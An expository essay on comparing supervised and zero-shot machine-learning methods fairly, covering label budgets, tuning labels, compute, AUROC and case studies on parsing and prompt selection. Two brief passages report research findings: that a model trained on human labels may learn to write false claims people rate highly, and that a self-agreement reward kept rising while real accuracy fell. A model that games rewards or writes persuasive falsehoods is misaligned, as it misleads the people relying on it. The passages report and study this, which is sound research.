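# Fair comparison of supervised and zero-shot methods in machine learning

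## What supervised and zero-shot methods are, and what resources they use

In machine learning, a supervised method learns a task from labelled examples, such as emails that people have sorted into spam and not spam. A zero-shot method attempts the task without fitting anything to labelled examples of it, usually by using a large model trained earlier for more general purposes. Research papers often compare the two. The result matters in practice because labels are expensive, especially when only an expert can supply them, and a zero-shot method that came close to a supervised one would save most of that expense. But the two methods rarely use the same resources. The supervised method may have thousands of labels, while the zero-shot method may have a far larger model and a hundred attempts at wording a prompt. Researchers disagree about which of these differences a fair comparison has to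 remove, and the disagreement is hard to follow without fixed terms and a way of counting what each method used.

### Kinds of method

A model has parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A method built on the model also has settings that somebody chooses, such as the wording of a prompt (the text instruction for a language model), which layer of the network to read, and when to stop training.

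A supervised method fits its parameters to labelled examples of the task. An unsupervised method fits its parameters to examples of the task without their labels. A zero-shot method works from a description of the task or from the names of the possible answers, without fitting to labelled examples of the task. The difference between unsupervised and zero-shot methods can be small. *Zero-Label Prompt Selection* (2022) chooses prompts without labels, but it needs real inputs from the task. In the paper, these inputs came from existing training data with the labels deleted, but someone with a brand-new task has no such collection of inputs.

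Few-shot methods get a handful of labelled examples. Some fit parameters to them, which is ordinary supervised learning with very little data. Others put the examples into the prompt without changing any parameters, which is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples this way, as many as the model's input window could hold. These examples take as much work to label as any others, so they belong in the method's label budget, which is the total number of labelled task examples it uses for fitting and tuning before the final test.

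"Supervised" and "zero-shot" describe whole methods, and the same model can be used in both. For example, an embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embedding models, measures classification by training a small classifier on those numbers with labelled data. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) instead compares each text's numbers with those of the candidate labels' descriptions and picks the nearest, which requires no labelled examples. A language model can also be used either way. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, is usually supervised. A prompted judge, a language model asked in words to classify a text with no training for that task, is zero-shot.

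### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

The term has at least three uses, and a method can satisfy one while failing another.

In image recognition, "zero-shot" traditionally means recognising classes never seen in training. In the set-up that Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Zero-Shot Learning*, a system trains on labelled photographs of some categories, then has to recognise others that it knows only through side information, such as a list of visible attributes. In the "generalized" version, the test images come from both old and new categories. A system can be zero-shot in this sense and still train on a great many labels. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, built a version for text in which a system trains on five of ten Yahoo topics, with 130,000 labelled texts for each (650,000 in total), and is then tested on all ten. By the definitions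 above, this system is supervised, and the test measures how well it extends to new classes.

For language models, "zero-shot" usually means no examples in the prompt. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) sorts prompts into zero-, one- and few-shot by the number of worked examples they contain, as the GPT-3 paper does. This definition doesn't cover how the rest of the method was chosen, so a zero-shot method can still benefit from labelled data. For example, on three multiple-choice benchmarks the GPT-3 team switched to a different formula for scoring the answers because it did better on held-out labelled data.

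In its strictest sense, zero-shot means using no task labels at all. Yin and colleagues require that the classifier never see labelled data for the target classes during its development. Aarab's definition rules out labelled examples both for training and for choosing between models. The Yahoo benchmark's track without training labels still includes 60,000 labelled texts for development, and a team that uses them to choose settings does not meet the strict definition.

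*Learning from Task Descriptions* (2020) distinguishes new classes within a familiar task from entirely new tasks, which a system must perform from a written description. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and widened "zero-shot" from unseen classes to unseen datasets. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet" and choosing the closest match. No parameter depends on the dataset's labelled images. However, the researchers acknowledged that they had repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets, often with thousands of examples each, while developing the model, and called this unrealistic for true zero-shot use.

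The strict meaning of zero-shot is the one that matters for anyone weighing the cost of labels, but it still allows a method to use labels from a different task. Yin and colleagues' own zero-shot classifier starts from a model trained on pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second. To classify a text, the classifier tests whether the text implies "this text is about sports", and so on through the candidate topics. With the largest models, it is hard to be sure that the labels came only from other tasks. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), there is almost never a guarantee that a benchmark is truly zero-shot for a language model, because the training data are so vast.

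### What a method can use

Researchers normally divide labelled data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, compare settings on the development set (also called a validation set), and measure the reported score on the test set, which nobody should consult earlier. In the Yahoo benchmark, these sets contain 650,000, 60,000 and 100,000 texts respectively.

Papers most readily report the labels used for fitting. Tuning labels are easier to overlook. These are labelled examples used to choose settings, prompts, layers, thresholds or stopping points without fitting parameters. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) use the term "tuned few-shot learning" for work that highlights its small number of training examples but uses a large development set to choose the prompt and other settings.

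Tuning also uses trials, each of which scores one setting of a method before the final test. Searching every combination of 20 layers and five thresholds takes 100 trials. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) searched over layers and thresholds for each baseline (a method against which a new method's gain is measured) and reported the best configuration, which gave the advantage of tuning to the competing methods. Researchers can just as easily tune their own method and leave the baseline at its default settings.

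Compute matters both in training and in use. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, compared with 11.5% for the earlier zero-shot system Visual N-Grams. The CLIP researchers warned against reading this as a comparison of methods, because CLIP's dataset was ten times larger, each prediction took nearly 100 times the compute, and training had probably taken over 1,000 times as much. Compute in use can also differ greatly between ways of estimating whether a language model's answer is wrong. Some need only that answer, while others sample several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree, and each extra answer takes more compute.

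Which methods can run depends on access to the model's internals. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box access (the output text only), gray-box access (some further signals, such as the probability of each word) and white-box access (activations and weights). Probes need white-box access, while a prompted judge can work with text alone.

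Pretraining data, which is used to train the underlying model before it is applied to a particular task, is the hardest resource to count. CLIP processed 12.8 billion images over 32 passes through its training data. A classifier trained from scratch on a few thousand labelled photographs uses far less data, even though it uses more task labels than zero-shot CLIP.

A method's score can be written as P(n, k, c), where n is the label budget, k the number of tuning trials and c the compute. P is best read as an average over random draws of the labelled examples, since one lucky set of 50 can make a method look better than it is. Perez and colleagues similarly define their target quantity as an expected error over training and development sets. The formula leaves out access and pretraining data, which need to be stated alongside it.

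The terms also interact. Scoring a setting normally takes labels, so k is rarely above zero when n is zero. A small n also limits the benefit of a large k. With 25 positive and 25 negative cases, a measured AUROC near 0.77 (a score explained below) has a standard error of about 0.07, so the setting that scores best in a hundred trials on those 50 cases may have done so by luck.

### Scoring a detector

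Many of these comparisons involve detectors. A detector gives each case a score and flags the case if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a detector scores ten answers from a language model. Six are right and four are wrong, and the wrong ones are the positive cases, which it should flag. The wrong answers get scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The right ones get 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10.

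At a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags three of the four wrong answers, so its true-positive rate (the share of positive cases flagged) is 0.75. It also flags one of the six right answers, so its false-positive rate (the share of negative cases flagged) is about 0.17. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers the true-positive rate to 0.50.

AUROC is the area under the curve that these two rates trace as the threshold moves, and it summarizes their trade-off in one number. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the four wrong answers and six right ones form 24 such pairs. The two highest-scoring wrong answers each score above all six right ones, the third scores above five, and the last scores above three. That makes 20 of 24 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.83.

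Kang and colleagues report that researchers in their field generally prefer measures of this kind because they avoid picking a cutoff for each method. But a detector in use needs a threshold, and setting one for a false-positive rate of 1% requires known negative cases. With 100 of them, the threshold depends on a single case. A zero-shot detector can therefore achieve its AUROC without using labels but still need some before anyone can use it.

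### An invented example

The following figures are made up. A zero-shot detector of wrong answers has an AUROC of P(0, 0, c) = 0.74 untuned, P(50, k, c) = 0.77 after tuning on 50 labels, and P(500, k, c) = 0.78 after tuning on 500. A probe, which can't be trained without labels, scores 0.76 with 50 labels and 0.84 with 500, including any labels held back for choosing its settings. The test set and compute are the same throughout.

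The three versions of the detector and two versions of the probe can be paired in six ways, and a paper might report any one of these pairings. A "point" here is 0.01 of AUROC.

| Zero-shot detector | Probe | Headline | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 0.74 | 500 labels, 0.84 | Training adds ten points | The same 500 labels would raise the detector by four |
| Untuned, 0.74 | 50 labels, 0.76 | Fifty labels are enough to beat zero-shot | Spent on tuning, those fifty put the detector ahead |
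| 50 labels, 0.77 | 50 labels, 0.76 | Zero-shot matches a trained probe | The detector used labels too, and falls behind by 500 |
| 500 labels, 0.78 | 50 labels, 0.76 | Zero-shot beats a trained probe | The detector had ten times as many labels |
| 50 labels, 0.77 | 500 labels, 0.84 | The probe wins by seven points | The probe had ten times as many labels |
| 500 labels, 0.78 | 500 labels, 0.84 | The probe wins by six points | At 50 labels the probe has no lead |

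The fourth row is the most misleading, because its headline can appear above a truthful statement that the detector involved no training. The first row is probably the most tempting for anyone promoting a probe. Its ten-point gap is the sum of two smaller gaps: 0.84 − 0.74 = (0.84 − 0.78) + (0.78 − 0.74). The methods differ by six points when both have 500 labels, and the detector gains the other four from having labels.

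The crossover point, the number of labels at which a supervised method begins to outperform its rival, also depends on whether the detector is tuned. The probe already outperforms the untuned detector at 50 labels, so that crossover is below 50. It overtakes a detector tuned on the same number of labels somewhere between 50 and 500 labels, or at about 70 if both scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the label count. The estimate of 70 is uncertain because the tuned detector's one-point lead at 50 labels could easily be chance. On a test set of 1,000 cases, half of them positive, each AUROC near 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.015.

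Even when two methods use the same number of labels, the choice between them also depends on access to the language model. The probe reads the model's activations, so someone who can only use the model through a commercial service that returns text can't run the probe to get the score of 0.84, however many labels they collect.

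## Three views of what makes a comparison fair

In the invented example, the winner depends on how many labels each method gets. Researchers have defended three rules for deciding this. Under the first, both methods get the same labels, tuning and underlying model. Under the second, each method gets whatever its users would have. The third plots the scores over a range of budgets instead of choosing one budget for each method. Each rule estimates a different quantity, so they aren't competing answers to the same question.

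### Equal resources

The argument for equal resources is the same as for any controlled experiment. If a new method has more labels, more tuning or a better model than its baseline, any of those could explain its higher score. A researcher can credit the difference to the method only when everything else is the same. The quantity to estimate is P₁(n, k, c) − P₂(n, k, c), the difference between the two methods at the same n, k and c.

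Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, applied this rule to methods that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The natural baseline for such a method is the same model trained on the labelled images alone. Two earlier papers had reported this baseline for supposedly the same model, but their accuracies differed by up to 15 percentage points. A new method could therefore seem much better just because it was compared with a poor version of the baseline. Oliver and colleagues rebuilt all the methods on one popular general-purpose network, so that no method would benefit from an architecture designed around it. They gave each method and the baseline 1,000 tuning trials. Under these conditions, the new methods' lead over the baseline shrank.

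Giving two methods the same labels is harder, because a method can use labels without training on them. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, studied parsers that learn from raw text to divide sentences into nested phrases. Developers of several of these "unsupervised" parsers had used 1,700 sentences with hand-made parse trees to choose settings or decide when to stop training. An ordinary supervised parser trained on those sentences did far better. Shi and colleagues proposed two protocols. Developers can use no labelled sentences and choose settings by a measure that needs none, or they can use as few as possible and compare their parser with a supervised one trained on the same few. Results from the two protocols shouldn't be compared with each other.

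Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, made the same complaint about weak supervision, in which simple rules label the training texts automatically and a model learns from the noisy result. Weak supervision is meant to reduce hand labelling, yet the leading methods relied on hand-labelled validation sets. Zhu and colleagues object that anyone who had those labels could have trained on them. They ask developers to report how they chose their settings and how many hand-labelled examples an ordinary few-shot method needs to do as well. Perez and colleagues give the most exact rule, which is that a few-shot method tuned on a validation set should be compared with a supervised method given the training and validation examples combined. The total number of these examples is the label budget n.

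These researchers also argue from practice. Oliver and colleagues point out that papers using one standard image benchmark trained on 1,000 labels and kept about 7,000 for validation, which nobody with a real problem would do. So when a method has used tuning labels, experimenters and users have reason to make the same demand.

Equal resources can still bring unequal benefits. A thousand trials may search two settings thoroughly but ten settings hardly at all. Oliver and colleagues ran their trials on the full validation set, as was common, but warned in the same paper that so much tuning might be futile with a validation set of realistic size. Using the same model for every method also rules out some useful questions. To see how well a model could do without unlabelled data, Oliver and colleagues trained a larger network on the labelled images alone, and conceded that comparing it with the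 other methods was unfair.

The test can also favour one side. Shi and colleagues note that an unsupervised parser may produce good parses that clash with the annotators' conventions. A parser trained on the annotators' trees learns those conventions along with the grammar, and both raise its score.

### Resources as used

A supervised method can't be trained with n = 0 labels, which is the number a strictly zero-shot method uses. To make the labels equal, the researcher has to give some to a method designed to work without them, and the result then describes a situation that the method's users are not in. Those who take this objection seriously prefer to compare each method under the conditions in which people would use it.

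The strongest case for this view is a task for which good labels can't exist because people cannot judge the answers reliably. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) consider such tasks in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. A language model trained on human labels for these tasks may learn to imitate human mistakes, or to write false claims that people rate highly. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw true answers out of a model without any external labels. In the experiments, methods could use a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of the hard task, and labelled examples of a much easier one, but not the proportion of true and false statements in the hard examples.

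Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on correct labels for the hard task. They call these probes "ceilings" and use them to measure how much performance is lost without labels. Someone who insisted on equal resources might treat them as competing methods, although nobody in the intended situation would have the labels to train one.

In more ordinary work, researchers can get labels, but only a few. Perez and colleagues had found that few-shot methods did much worse when researchers couldn't use extra labelled examples to choose the prompt. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that users needn't find the best prompt. In their method, PET, the user writes several instructions for the task, and a separate copy of a language model is trained with each one on the few labelled examples. Those copies then label a larger set of texts, which are used to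 train a final classifier.

Schick and Schütze first tried 23 prompt patterns on each of three public datasets. Based on the results, they decided to phrase each task as a question, write roughly four patterns, and mostly keep the default settings. They then applied these rules to RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each. RAFT has no labelled development or test set, so entrants can tune only on those 50 examples. On macro F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, PET averaged 69.6 out of 100, compared with 62.7 for the much larger GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans. Schick and Schütze regard written instructions as legitimate input because a person who wants a classifier usually knows what it is for and can explain it.

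Whether PET met Perez and colleagues' standard is debatable. Its working rules came from labelled data for other tasks, and Perez and colleagues put methods developed that way in a separate category, which they say should not be compared directly with methods that have only the task's own examples. Labels on three public datasets are free to a user with a new task, but they are extra help to a scientist who wants to know how much a model can learn from 50 examples. PET's final classifier also trained on RAFT's test texts without their labels, which the RAFT rules allowed. This is possible for someone sorting a fixed archive, but not for someone filtering messages that haven't arrived yet.

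Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Agents That Matter* why both sides can be right. They write about agents, systems in which a language model works through a task in many steps. A scientist who wants to know which change to a model or its training data improved accuracy should hold compute equal, while a buyer choosing a system should look at its actual price. A test built for the scientist can mislead the buyer. In one benchmark, a model answers all the questions about a novel at once, so it processes the book only once. A system that retrieves only the relevant passages then costs half as much as one that takes in the whole book. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and then retrieval costs less than a twentieth as much, with similar accuracy.

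The buyer wants to know P₁(n₁, k₁, c₁) − P₂(n₂, k₂, c₂), the difference in performance when each method has its own labels, trials and compute. This difference combines the effect of the method with the effect of its resources. That is fine for choosing between two packages of method and resources, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method itself.

This approach is weak because somebody has to decide who the users are. A developer can assume that users have 500 labels when testing a new probe and none when testing its rival. Kapoor and colleagues criticise a similar choice by the company Mistral, which promoted its Mixtral 8x7B model by comparing active parameters, the part of a model that runs for each piece of text. By that measure, Mixtral looked about as costly to run as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider was charging twice as much for it in June 2024.

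Experiments meant to match real use can also fail to do so. Canavan and colleagues used scores on a labelled set of maths problems to choose which layer their probes would read. For the fully unsupervised probes, they also used labels to decide whether a high probe score meant "true" or "false". A user without labels couldn't make either choice this way.

Such a user also couldn't tell whether the method was working. Schick and Schütze retrained any model that got under half of its own training examples right or gave every text the same answer, but these checks catch only severe failures. They admit that nobody can know in advance how well PET will do on a given task. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method may fail unnoticed until the failure is catastrophic. I therefore think the lack of labels is a better reason to study label-free methods than to trust them.

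### The whole curve

Any single comparison fixes n, k and c, and another researcher could choose different values and get the opposite result. Some researchers therefore report the score as a function of the budget, so that readers can look up the score for their own budget.

For labels, this means plotting each method's score against n and finding the crossover point. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) used such plots in *Stronger Than You Think* to answer Zhu and colleagues. Zhang's team counts weak supervision as useful if labelling a trivial number of examples by hand can't match it, and the crossover came after 1,000 labels on several tasks that the team considers more realistic. Both approaches have the same hand-labelled examples at each point on the plot, so the plot is a series of equal-resource comparisons.

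The number of labels a supervised classifier needs to overtake a zero-shot model can vary widely between datasets. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied Jev, a commercial zero-shot model that assigns a probability to each answer option its caller supplies. A supervised classifier overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech. On one dataset of user requests, the classifier needed 2,500 to 5,000 labels, and on another it never clearly got ahead, even with the full training set. A comparison at 1,000 labels could therefore favor either model, depending on the dataset.

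*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar curve for tuning trials, showing the validation score a researcher should expect from the best of k random settings. Let F(v) be the share of trials that score v or less. The chance that all k trials score v or less is F(v)ᵏ, which gives the probability of each possible best score and so the expected best. Suppose three trials score 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78. With one trial, the expected best is the mean, 0.740. With two, the probabilities that the best is 0.70, 0.74 or 0.78 are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the expected best is 0.758. The calculation needs no new experiments because it uses tuning scores that researchers already have but usually discard.

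In one of Dodge and colleagues' tests, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had a higher expected score than a neural network for budgets of up to about 10 trials, but the network was better with more. A paper that gave only the best result from 50 trials of each would have shown the network ahead, and a reader with time for five trials would have picked the wrong method.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate tends to be too low and gives poor confidence intervals. For the three invented trials, the formula gives 0.758 because it lets one trial count twice in the same pair, while averaging over pairs of different trials gives 0.767. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators by how often they led to choosing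 the wrong one of two models. The two biased estimators led to the fewest wrong choices, which suggests that a small bias matters less than how much the estimates vary.

For compute, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) recommend plotting accuracy against cost and marking the Pareto frontier, the systems that no rival beats on both. They think this is necessary even for researchers who don't care about cost, because a system can improve its accuracy just by trying again. On a set of programming problems, none of the published agents they tested was significantly more accurate than a simple strategy of retrying, and one cost over 50 times as much. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives such frontiers for nine benchmarks. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30% and its o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost, a saving that a ranking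 by accuracy alone would not show.

Costs also depend on how much people use a system. The 2024 paper separates one-time costs, such as searching for a good prompt, from the cost of each run. In one experiment, spending more on the search made the system cheaper overall after 1,350 tasks. Labels are a one-time cost too, so a probe that needs 500 of them may be worth the cost for checking a million answers but not for checking a thousand.

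Estimating curves takes a lot of data, and small differences along them may be noise. Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, re-examined Holistic Agent Leaderboard records on seven benchmarks. Of the 35 steps along the accuracy–cost frontiers, 27 were statistically unresolved, so the evidence was too weak to show that the next, more expensive agent was any more accurate. Reported costs differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

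Combining curves from different papers is harder still. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) surveys 46 studies on finding security flaws in code with few labels. Some give a fixed number of labelled examples, others give a percentage of the dataset, and the rest only describe labels as scarce. Eleven use zero-shot methods or no training, and such papers rarely state how many examples or expert decisions went into the method.

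A researcher who plots a curve of scores against the number of labels still has to choose between the other two rules when deciding how much tuning and compute each method gets. These amounts can be equal or match what users would have. I still find the curve the most useful of the three reports, because readers can get either an equal-resource comparison or an as-used one from it, as long as it covers the right budgets.

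### The detector and the probe again

Each rule suits a different reader of the invented example. A researcher who wants to know whether training a probe gets more out of labels than tuning a detector should compare the two with equal resources. That researcher should report that the probe leads by six points with 500 labels each and has no lead with 50.

Comparing methods as they would be used gives results that depend on the user. A company that launched its product yesterday has no labels, so it can only use the untuned detector, which scores 0.74. A hospital with access to the model's activations and 500 answers already checked by doctors can use the probe, which scores 0.84. The ten-point difference between these options is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to pay for labels. If a doctor needs six minutes to check each answer, gaining those ten points takes 50 hours of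 work.

The curve also lets us estimate results for label budgets that nobody tested. Under the same assumption that put the crossover at about 70 labels, the tuned detector would reach about 0.776 at 200 labels and the probe about 0.808. These estimates are rough because each line is based on only two labelled budgets, and a real paper would need several more.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, most of which experiments can at least narrow.

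*Do tuning labels count?* Those who want equal resources count every labelled example of the task, whatever its use, while those who compare methods as used would count only the labels that the next user has to collect again. This choice can change a result. Iqbal and colleagues trained a small add-on to an open model, and the resulting classifier narrowly beat Jev on the dataset where the other classifier had failed to, but the lead disappeared when the labels used to choose between versions had to come out of the same total.

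How useful zero-shot methods are depends on the crossover, the number of labels a supervised method needs to outperform them. If ten labels are usually enough, zero-shot methods matter mainly where labels are impossible to get or come too late. If it takes thousands, they suit many ordinary projects.

A fair baseline needs at least as much tuning as the new method. Oliver and colleagues also wanted the new method compared with a model first trained on a different labelled dataset, because practitioners often start from such a model. That baseline uses extra labelled data, so the new method can look worse than it would in a comparison with equal resources.

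People disagree about whether a fair comparison has to account for pretraining. A probe and a prompt can use the same language model, so their pretraining is equal, but CLIP is pretrained and an image classifier trained from scratch is not. That difference may not matter to a user who can download CLIP, but a scientist comparing ways of learning has to consider it. The disagreement is sharper if the pretraining data included labels for the task, because then the method isn't zero-shot.

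*Does a lead survive on new data?* A supervised method may learn quirks of the place its labels came from and lose its advantage elsewhere. Label-free methods can also fail, and none that Canavan and colleagues tested was reliable on their harder datasets. Iqbal and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by changing the proportions of the classes in their test data and measuring the gap between each system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Averaged over 2,000 simulated mixtures, the increase in this gap differed by at most one percentage point between the supervised classifier and Jev. But the texts within each class stayed the same, and a classifier trained in one hospital and used in another would also face new texts.

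## Whether labels used only for tuning count as supervision

Researchers who want the compared methods to have equal resources count tuning labels as supervision. One objection is that picking one setting out of ten uses far less information from the labels than training on them would. Researchers can test this by comparing a method's results with and without tuning labels, then training a supervised method on the same labels as a further comparison.

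### How labels get into a label-free method

Many label-free methods improve for a while and then get worse, so someone has to decide when to stop training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a language model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to each maths problem, which requires no answer key. At first, the model's accuracy on competition problems matched or beat that of a model trained with the key. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. This happened in nearly every setting tested, and even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 training steps. The reward alone doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall, so stopping in time requires some true answers or a rule developed using them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which used a language model's judgements as the reward, found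 a similar weakness in long runs and reports that early stopping or a few true labels reduce it.

Developers can also use labels to tune prompts. Perez and colleagues noticed in CLIP's published code that its developers had tuned the prompts and class names on ImageNet's training set, which has 1.28 million labelled images. The developers reported a 5% gain in accuracy from tuning the prompts alone. CLIP's ImageNet score therefore depended partly on ImageNet labels.

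Methods that use a model's activations require choosing a layer, and often a threshold. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) trains a detector of hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. It roughly scores each unlabelled answer using the model's activations, treats answers above a threshold as false and the rest as true, then trains a classifier on these guesses. Du and colleagues describe the method as needing no human annotation, but they used 100 validation questions with known answers to choose the layer and the threshold.

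A score that helps separate right answers from wrong ones may still rank them in reverse. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested predictive entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is across several sampled answers, in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*. Higher uncertainty should mean that an answer is more likely to be wrong, but on one dataset, with a Llama model, the AUROC was 0.360, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.640, and a few dozen labels would usually be enough to show that the score needed reversing. The right direction can't simply be copied from another model, because with a Mistral model the unreversed score reached 0.611 on the same dataset. Some unsupervised probes have the same problem. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) used labels to set the direction of one in *OpenHalDet*, as Canavan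 and colleagues did.

The amount of information a method takes from labels is a poor guide to how much they raise its score. Choosing one of m options takes at most log₂ m bits, which is one bit for a sign and five bits for one of 32 layers, while 100 yes-or-no labels can hold up to 100 bits. Yet choosing the sign raised AUROC by 0.28 in the Llama example.

### Unsupervised parsers and 15 labelled sentences

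The parsing experiment by Shi and colleagues is the most direct test, because both sides got the same labels, which were hand-made parse trees for sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. All the parsers could also learn from about 40,000 more sentences without trees.

Two of the four unsupervised parsers, PRPN and ON-LSTM, learn to predict the next word and infer phrases from a measure of distance between neighbouring words. DIORA learns to reconstruct words from representations of the phrases around them, and Compound PCFG fits a probabilistic grammar. In the condition without labels, Shi and colleagues chose each parser's settings by how well it predicted or reconstructed text. In the other conditions, they chose the settings that gave the best parses of 15, 55 or 1,700 labelled sentences.

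They trained an ordinary supervised parser on most of those same sentences and tuned it on the rest. The splits were 10 sentences for training and 5 for tuning, then 50 and 5, then 1,600 and 100. They scored parsers by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser found.

| Parser | 0 labels | 15 labels | 55 labels | 1,700 labels |
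|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN, tuned | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| DIORA, tuned | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Compound PCFG, tuned | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| ON-LSTM, tuned | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Supervised | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Supervised, with augmentation | – | 52.5 | 58.5 | 82.6 |
| Supervised, with augmentation and self-training | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

Tuning with fifteen labels raised ON-LSTM's score by 12.5 points and moved it from last to first among the unsupervised parsers. The other three gained 0 to 2.2 points. So a ranking of "unsupervised" parsers can depend on whether their developers used any parse trees for tuning.

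Nearly all the benefit of tuning came from the first 15 labeled sentences. Going from 15 to 1,700 added half a point to ON-LSTM's score and 39.1 points to the plain supervised parser's. With 15 labeled sentences, the tuned ON-LSTM beat the supervised parser by 9.4 points. The supervised parser led by 4.4 points with 55 sentences and by 29.2 with 1,700.

The last two rows of the table show what the supervised parser gained from augmentation and self-training. Augmentation creates new training sentences by swapping phrases between parsed ones. Self-training uses a parser to label sentences that have no trees, then trains a new parser on the result. Together they put the supervised parser 1.9 points ahead with only 15 labels.

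Shi and colleagues checked whether ON-LSTM could have gained as much from the same additions, which would have made the comparison unfair. On a different set of test sentences, five rounds of self-training raised the tuned ON-LSTM from 50.2 to 52.1 and the augmented supervised parser from 53.3 to 56.6. Adding augmented sentences to ON-LSTM's training text lowered its score from 52.0 to 48.2.

The exact result at 15 labels is still fragile. The scores in the table come from one set of 15 sentences, and all the parsers were sensitive to vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words instead of 35,000, the supervised parser was ahead at 15 labels even without the additions.

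Tuning on fifteen labeled trees raised the score that a paper would report for ON-LSTM, whether or not it led to better grammar. Shi and colleagues caution that good parses can clash with the annotators' conventions, so the tuned settings may only follow those conventions better. Testing the parsers on a practical task such as translation, as Shi and colleagues suggest, could help to show whether the grammar also improved.

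### Choosing a prompt from five examples

Parser developers got most of the benefit of tuning from 15 sentences, but Perez and colleagues found that choosing prompts with so few examples is much harder. In their main test, nine language models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters had to complete facts, such as where Dante was born. There were 41 types of fact and about 12 candidate wordings for each. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the aim was to choose the wording using only those five.

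They tried two standard rules. Cross-validation puts four of the examples in the prompt, measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been left out once. Minimum description length adds the examples one at a time and measures how well the model predicts each from those before it. For N examples with questions xᵢ and answers yᵢ, the scores are

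- cross-validation: the average over i of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other N − 1 examples)
- minimum description length: the average over i of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, examples 1 to i − 1)

Lower scores are better in both cases. Perez and colleagues averaged each score over all 120 orders of the five examples, because the order affects a model's answers.

Both rules did slightly better than choosing a prompt at random. They closed 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and the prompts they chose were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best one. They were also unreliable. For most of the models, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. More computation didn't help beyond a certain point, and using up to 40 examples didn't consistently improve the results.

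The gap of 5 to 7 points is probably a slight overestimate. The "best" prompt was chosen for its accuracy on the test examples, so some of its lead was luck. A developer who chose a prompt on a separate held-out set would see a smaller gap.

Perez and colleagues also tested ways to choose when to stop training, using ADAPET, a method that trains a language model on 32 labelled examples. Its developers had used extra validation examples to choose the stopping point and how many words to hide from the model during training. On a set of eight language tasks, the 16 combinations of these two settings had a mean score of 73.9, and the best combination scored 77.2. Combinations chosen by minimum description length averaged 73.4 and those chosen by cross-validation 73.0, so using the 32 training examples to choose was no better than picking at random.

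Without the extra validation labels, ADAPET performed worse than PET and iPET, two earlier methods it had seemed to beat. But Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone designed methods as elaborate as PET and iPET without consulting validation examples, so the earlier results may also have benefited from unreported validation data.

Schick and Schütze reply that users needn't find the best prompt, and they base this on tests of PET. By combining prompts, PET did better than the best of its 23 prompts did alone. Four prompts worked almost as well as all 23. Adding prompts made of random words barely changed the results, even when these outnumbered the sensible ones.

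They also defended using default settings. Of the three settings they varied, the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, had the largest effect. The same two learning rates worked best on all three datasets, and both were common in earlier research, so someone with a new task could use either without tuning labels.

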